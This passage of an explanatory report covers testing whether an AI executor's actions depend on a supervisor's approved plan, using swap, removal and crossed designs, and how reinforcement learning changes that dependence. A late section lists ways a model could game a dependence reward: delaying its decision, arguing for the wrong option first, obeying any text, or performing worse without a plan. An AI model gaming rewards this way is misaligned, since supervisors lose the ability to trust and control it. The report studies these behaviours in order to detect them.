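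Information about who normally receives the treatment can also help. In a made-up lawsuit over a drug, Tian and Pearl suppose that 16 of every 1,000 people assigned the drug in an experiment die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 assigned no drug. Those figures alone suggest that the drug was necessary for only 12.5% of deaths among users. But when people choose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

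If half the population uses the drug, non-users who die make up 14 of every 1,000 people. According to the experiment, the same number would die if nobody took the drug, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug was therefore necessary for all the deaths among its users. Tian and Pearl made up the numbers to show what the method can do. A shop that writes plans for only some complaints could combine its ordinary logs with a randomized test in the same way, if both cover the same mix of complaints.

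### Separating causes that agree

#### Opposing the habit or removing a cue

The most direct approach is to swap in a plan that opposes the executor's habit, such as a refund plan for an executor that usually replaces damaged goods. A low refund rate would be hard to interpret, because a plan that fails to override a strong habit might still be enough to determine the action when the executor has no clear preference.

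The tester can also remove a competing cue from the prompt. For example, the complaint could end with "please help" instead of "please send a new one", and the order record could omit a note about free replacements. The edited text should still contain everything the executor needs for the task. Otherwise the executor may run into tool errors or ask questions that have nothing to do with the plan.

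#### Crossing the plan with the cue

Changing only the plan or only the cue can hide the effect of both. A two-by-two design tests all four combinations. Suppose the cue is a note in the order record that reads "eligible for free replacement". These hypothetical figures are the percentage of runs in which the executor ships a replacement:

| | Plan calls for a replacement | No plan | Effect of the plan |
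|---|---|---|---|
| Note present | 99 | 92 | 7 points |
| Note absent | 90 | 20 | 70 points |
| Effect of the note | 9 points | 72 points | |

Either the plan or the note alone makes a replacement very likely. A tester who kept the note in every run would find that the plan adds 7 points, and one who kept the plan in every run would find that the note adds 9. Each tester might dismiss a cause that adds at least 70 points when the other is absent.

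The interaction is the difference between the plan's two effects, 7 − 70 = −63 points. A tester should expect a large negative interaction when either cause is enough. If the plan worked only together with the note, for example because it called for a replacement "if the record allows one", the interaction would be positive. If the executor ignored the plan, both plan effects would be close to zero.

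PN and PS show what has changed between the rows. Assuming that the plan never prevents a replacement:

- With the note, PN = 7/99 ≈ 0.07 and PS = 7/8 ≈ 0.88.
- Without the note, PN = 70/90 ≈ 0.78 and PS = 70/80 ≈ 0.88.

The plan is equally sufficient in both rows. It is rarely necessary when the note is present, but in the few runs where the note isn't enough, the plan works as well as it does without the note.

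With 100 runs in each cell, the interaction has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would be easy to detect. Comparing the two values of PS takes many more runs. If 3 of the 100 runs with both the plan and the note ended without a replacement, instead of 1, the PS in that row would fall from 0.88 to 0.63.

Li and colleagues' experiment with the order of the account list is a real example of a crossed design. In the retail tasks, Luna always opened A under plan A, but without a plan it did so only when A came first in the list. Either the plan or the first position was therefore enough for Luna to open A. This doesn't exactly match the kettle table, because reversing the list put B first, which gave Luna a cue for B instead of removing the cue for A.

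A two-by-two table can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Either cause is enough in both cases, so the four percentages could be identical. The tester has to look for differences in how the executor reaches its choice, such as the policy lookup. Timing can also help if the executor has the plan from the start but sees the note only after opening the order. The tester can force a choice of remedy just before the executor sees the note. If it already chooses a replacement in nearly every run with the plan, the plan was enough before the note appeared. The executor might still reconsider when it reads the note, so this is evidence of preemption but not proof.

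#### Deleting redundant steps together

If the warranty step and the replacement step are each enough to get the kettle shipped, the tester has to delete both to see their effect. The results might be:

| Steps deleted | Replacement rate | Fall from the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – |
| Step 3 | 95% | 1 point |
| Step 4 | 93% | 3 points |
| Both | 60% | 36 points |

The two separate effects add up to 4 points, about a ninth of the steps' joint effect. A later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* adopts, tests a possible cause while holding other variables at their actual values. Under that version, two merged fires are a cause only as a pair, because each would keep burning without the other. The two plan steps would likewise be a joint cause.

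Deleting steps in groups can also make an irrelevant step look important. Wright and Puppe raise this objection to legal tests that group conditions together. Removing steps 1, 3 and 4 would also reduce replacements, but that doesn't show that verifying the customer's identity influenced the remedy. The tester should therefore check whether a smaller group has the same effect, as Halpern and Pearl's third condition requires.

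The number of runs needed to test every group of steps grows quickly with the length of the plan. An eight-step plan has 28 pairs of steps and 256 combinations of kept and deleted steps. At 100 runs each, the pairs alone would take 2,800 runs. It makes more sense to start with steps that suggest the same action, and to delete any reminder or summary that repeats them.

### Whether acting the same anyway is following the plan

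Suppose Luna opens record A under plan A and would also have opened it with no plan. One view is that Luna still followed the plan. A driver who knows the way can follow a passenger's directions even when they match the route the driver would have taken, as long as the driver would have turned left if told to. Luna's response to plan B is evidence that it would adapt in the same way. The NESS test also allows the plan to be a cause when the default alone would have been enough for Luna to open record A.

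The other view is that Luna followed the plan only if it acted because of the plan in that run. The driver might be daydreaming and take the usual route without hearing the directions. An executor could likewise act out of habit and use the plan only when it detects a conflict. It would then respond to a swap, even though the plan played no active part in the runs where it agreed with the habit. On this view, the executor did not follow the plan in those runs, although its actions matched it.

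The first view is more useful to a supervisor who wants to control the executor by editing its plan. That supervisor needs to know whether a different plan would change the action, and it matters less whether the current plan was necessary.

The second view matters more for crediting the plan. If the executor would nearly always have done the same thing without a plan, the supervisor can't claim that writing one improved the result. A supervisor investigating a particular shipment also needs evidence about what happened in that run, which the response to a swap can't provide.

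### Reading removal and swap results together

Removing and swapping the plan produce four broad patterns. An effect counts as small here only if the test was precise enough to rule out a large one, since a wide interval around zero would be consistent with all four patterns.

| Effect of removal | Effect of a swap | Explanations still open | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The executor ignores the plan; a habit or cue overrides both plans; the executor reads the new plan but rejects it; text shared by both plans calls for the same action | Remove the cue, check the shared text, and look for comments about the new plan |
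| Small | Large | The plan and the default are each enough; the plan preempts a backup; the executor uses the plan only when it conflicts with the default | Cross the plan with the cue, and compare the routes with and without the plan |
| Large | Small | Receiving any plan changes the action; steps shared by both plans produce it; the executor misses the part that differs | Try a sham plan, delete the shared steps, and state the difference another way |
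| Large | Large | The plan controls a choice that the default leaves open or opposes; removal and the swap both disrupt the run | Check whether the swap increases the action that the new plan calls for |

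## Repeating the test during training and rewarding dependence

The results of a plan test apply to one version of an executor and may not hold after further training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. If the reward depends only on the final result, such as whether the executor resolved the complaint, training does not directly reward following the plan. The tester can check whether such training weakens adherence by repeating the test on successive checkpoints, the copies of the model that a developer saves during training.

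### Testing successive checkpoints

The procedure is:

1. Before training, write a pair of equally valid plans for each task. Save the starting states, prompts and scoring rules, and keep them all out of the training data.
2. Run every checkpoint equally often under plan A, under plan B and without a plan.
3. Report D, R and the default behavior together, along with the share of runs that end in tool errors or other outcomes.
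4. To draw conclusions about the training method rather than one model, repeat the training with several random seeds.

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) used frozen pairs this way to study models that reason in hidden states instead of words. Each question asked which of two items a chain of stated links led to, and a paired version changed one link so that the other item became the right answer. They ran the same 405 pairs at every checkpoint while training gradually replaced a small GPT-2 model's written steps with hidden states. Over ten passes through the training data, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Among the questions the model got right, the share of answers that switched when the link changed fell from 69.5% to 28.3%.

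A second training method produced a model that switched only 3.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the best checkpoint of the first. Both figures are low, but the first model had lost some of its earlier ability to respond to the edits, while the second had hardly responded at any checkpoint. When the researchers postponed the training stage at which the first model's responsiveness dropped, the drop also came later, which is good evidence that the stage caused it. The training was supervised and involved no plans, so the study is more useful as an example of the procedure than as an estimate of what happens to executors.

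### When R falls but D does not

In the shop's swap test, plan A puts the order record first and plan B puts the warranty record first. Suppose that before training, an executor without a plan often asks the customer needless questions instead of opening either record, and that training on resolved complaints teaches it to open the order record immediately. The table shows how often it opens the order record first, in percent, with two hypothetical outcomes of the training.

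| Checkpoint | Plan A | No plan | Plan B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 55 | 5 | 40 | 90 |
| After training, outcome 1 | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| After training, outcome 2 | 95 | 90 | 60 | 5 | 35 |

In outcome 1, R falls from 40 to 5 points because the executor has improved without a plan. It still follows plan B as often as before, so the plan still controls what it does. In outcome 2, R falls by the same amount, but the executor opens the order first in 60% of runs even when the plan puts the warranty first. The new habit often overrides the plan, and only D detects this.

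A fall in D also needs checking, because training may have made the executor much better at resolving complaints when it starts with the order. The two plans would then no longer be equally good for it, and it would have a reason to override plan B. The tester should therefore compare success rates under both plans at every checkpoint. Detecting a fall in D from 90 to 80 points takes about 220 independent runs per plan at each checkpoint.

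### Measurements before and after reinforcement learning

The closest published measurements concern models' own reasoning, or hints in the prompt, rather than approved plans. *Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to rate the quality of images and rewarded them for matching people's ratings. It then replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning the same model had written about a different image. It scored the models by rank correlation with people's ratings, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

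| Model | Own reasoning | Reasoning about another image | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.601 | 0.053 | 0.548 |
| 7B, after training | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.084 |
| 32B, before training | 0.576 | −0.038 | 0.614 |
| 32B, after training | 0.819 | 0.393 | 0.426 |

Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length changed these correlations by at most 0.05, both before and after training, so a test that only removed the reasoning would have missed almost all of the change. However, reasoning about another image is wrong for the image in the prompt, and a model that has become better at judging images should be more likely to reject it. An equally valid plan contains no such error, so D might fall less.

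Another of their experiments is closer to a plan swap. The prompt included an unverified preliminary rating of either 4.5 or 1.5, and the researchers measured how much higher the model rated the same image when it saw the higher hint instead of the lower one. The difference was 0.82 points before training. It fell to 0.007 after training with randomly assigned hints, and rose to 1.37 after training in which the hint matched the image's quality about 90% of the time. Only one model was trained per condition, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the contrast is very large. Training on results can apparently erase or strengthen the influence of supplied text, depending on whether following it earns reward. An executor trained on complaints where either order of records earns full reward might therefore learn to ignore the order in its plan.

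In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at every token and averaged how far the probability of its answer moved. After reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of problem, this measure had fallen for 19 of them. It rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. Like R, it can fall because the model has learned to do without the text. That seems to have happened here, since training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well on the problems where little dependence remained. The results are good evidence that the reasoning became unnecessary, but weaker evidence that different reasoning would no longer change the answer.

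Han and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. They suggest this happens because reinforcement learning rewards the format and the final answer, whereas supervised training rewards the whole text. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) as finding that models follow a corrupted step less after being trained to reason, though this may only be because they repair more mistakes.

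Training doesn't always reduce dependence. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) had models track four boxes through a series of swaps, writing down the positions after each one. For Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, reliance on the written steps differed by no more than 0.03 before and after post-training, which follows a model's initial training on general text. The models performed at chance without the written steps, so they had no other way to get the answer. Training may weaken dependence mainly when the model has another way to earn the reward.

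### LIFT

If ordinary training doesn't preserve dependence, a developer could train for it directly. Swaroop and colleagues released LIFT in September 2025 and later revised it. It works as follows:

1. The model writes reasoning for 1,000 questions.
2. Software replaces one step at a time with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, reworded to match the model's style, and the model continues from there.
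3. The score is how much the replacement and the new continuation lower the log-probability of the original answer.
4. The method keeps continuations that score between 0.5 and 8. Lower scores usually mean that the model ignored or corrected the replaced step, and higher ones that the text is incoherent.
5. The model trains on the text after the replaced step, with more weight on high-scoring examples. The highest-scoring ones also get the correct answer added at the end.

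The table compares LIFT with training only for accurate answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The static check leaves the later steps unchanged after the replacement. The truncation check is the log-probability score for cutting the reasoning short.

| Model | LIFT score | Static check | Truncation check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
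| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.71 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90% → 90% |

LIFT doesn't train on either check, so improvement on both is evidence that the models learned something more general than the training score. The truncation check is more independent because it doesn't insert any text. But its score would also rise if the models had become worse at answering without reasoning, and the published comparison doesn't include the LIFT models' accuracy without reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 50% to 41%, and the published intervals don't overlap.

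Without the added correct answers, dependence rose further and accuracy fell sharply. Qwen3-8B's dependence score on GSM8K reached 3.14, but it solved only 39% of the problems. The researchers warn that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is.

### Why2Speak

In August 2026, Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, reported on a reward for dependence in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation, reasoned about it, and decided whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. The reward was:

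r = 1[correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The term 1[correct] is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The term dep is 1 if the decision after the complete reasoning differs from the decision after truncated reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The reward for a correct decision is therefore 1, or 1.3 if dep is also 1.

An independent check compared truncation with filler. In one set of runs, cutting the reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of truncation therefore came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model towards speaking almost every time, as it did without reasoning. The 12.6-point gap measures how much the content of the first half kept the decision from changing.

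| Training | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Reward for correct decisions only, three seeds | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Reward with the dependence bonus, three seeds | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The bonus did not raise the gap above the original model's. The gap averaged 8.4 points with the bonus and 2.9 without it, but this difference is about as large as its standard error. Mendi and Bent rightly conclude that the bonus had no measurable benefit, though three runs per reward can't rule out that it prevented some decline in the gap.

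The training may also have been too weak to test the bonus properly. The algorithm learns only when attempts at the same prompt receive different rewards, and in the original setup, every attempt received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. Stronger training still didn't improve the decisions, but that doesn't settle whether it could have increased dependence.

### Earning the reward without following the plan

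With only two options, a correct final decision can differ from the truncated one only if the truncated one is wrong. The bonus in *Why2Speak* therefore rewards reasoning that would have led to a mistake if it had stopped early. Among models whose final decisions are always correct, one that reaches its decision before the cut receives an average reward of 1.00. One that reveals nothing until its last line, and guesses when cut off, averages 1.15. One that always argues for the wrong option first averages 1.30.

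A model could therefore get more reward by delaying its decision to the last step. No experiment here has shown a model learning to do this. In Mendi and Bent's original model, classifiers predicted the decision from the internal activations no better than from the prompt's text until after the 75% mark, so the model already decided late before any training. Reinforcement learning didn't visibly change the activations before or after the reasoning, but the researchers did not track the trained models during it.

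A model can also earn a dependence reward by obeying any supplied text, including its errors. LIFT encourages this because it mostly discards continuations in which the model corrected the replaced step. Researchers have partly observed the result, since a higher LIFT score means an irrelevant fact throws the model off more. Nobody has shown that such a model would also carry out a mistaken refund. A swap can't expose this problem, because an executor that obeys everything has a D of 100 points.

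The model might also depend on having some text there, whatever it contains. Mendi and Bent suggest that this is why their bonus failed. Their explanation fits the filler results, but they did not test it separately. Finally, a model could earn a reward based on removing the plan by performing worse without one.

The tester can look for each of these with perturbations that the training never used:

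| Unintended behavior | Status | Perturbation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the decision to the last step | Argued | Swap an early plan step and keep the last one; cut the plan at several points |
| Argues for the wrong option first | Argued | Force a choice at several points and compare it with the default |
| Obeys any text | Partly observed | Insert errors the executor should catch; put the same instruction in a tool result |
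| Depends on the presence of text | Suggested by the filler results | Use a sham plan of the same length |
| Performs worse without a plan | Argued | Compare task success without a plan before and after training |

### Whether to reward dependence

Liu and colleagues argue that plan compliance should be "a process-level signal rather than a maximized objective", because agents sometimes do better by adapting a plan. They propose using compliance scores during a run to trigger reminders or revise the plan. In training, they would use the scores to teach agents to follow suitable plans while staying free to adapt. They are partly concerned that agents memorize workflows. If every training task came with the same four-phase plan, an agent could maximize its compliance by memorizing the phases without ever reading the plan.

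Supervisors still have a reason to reward dependence. When they approve a plan, they need it to control the executor, and the experiment with preliminary ratings suggests that training on results can remove the influence of text that doesn't help earn the reward. Rewarding dependence also doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Yu and colleagues added rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and is enough to recover it. They matched the accuracy of ordinary training and improved both measures. Because they rewarded those same measures, the improvement alone doesn't rule out the behaviors in the table.

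Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward unchanged rather than adding one for dependence. They change how the model learns from the reward, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update. This made models' use of shortcuts more visible in their reasoning. The method doesn't transfer directly to approved plans, because the plan is usually in the prompt too.

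For an executor, a reward based on swaps would be better than one based on truncation. The developer could randomly assign one of two valid plans to each attempt and reward the executor only if it resolves the complaint and takes the action specified in its plan. An executor that always acts out of habit would earn half the available reward, however good its habit is. Training should also include plans with obvious mistakes and reward the executor for pointing them out, so that it doesn't learn to obey everything. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' objection to maximizing compliance, because the executor earns nothing extra for carrying out a bad step.
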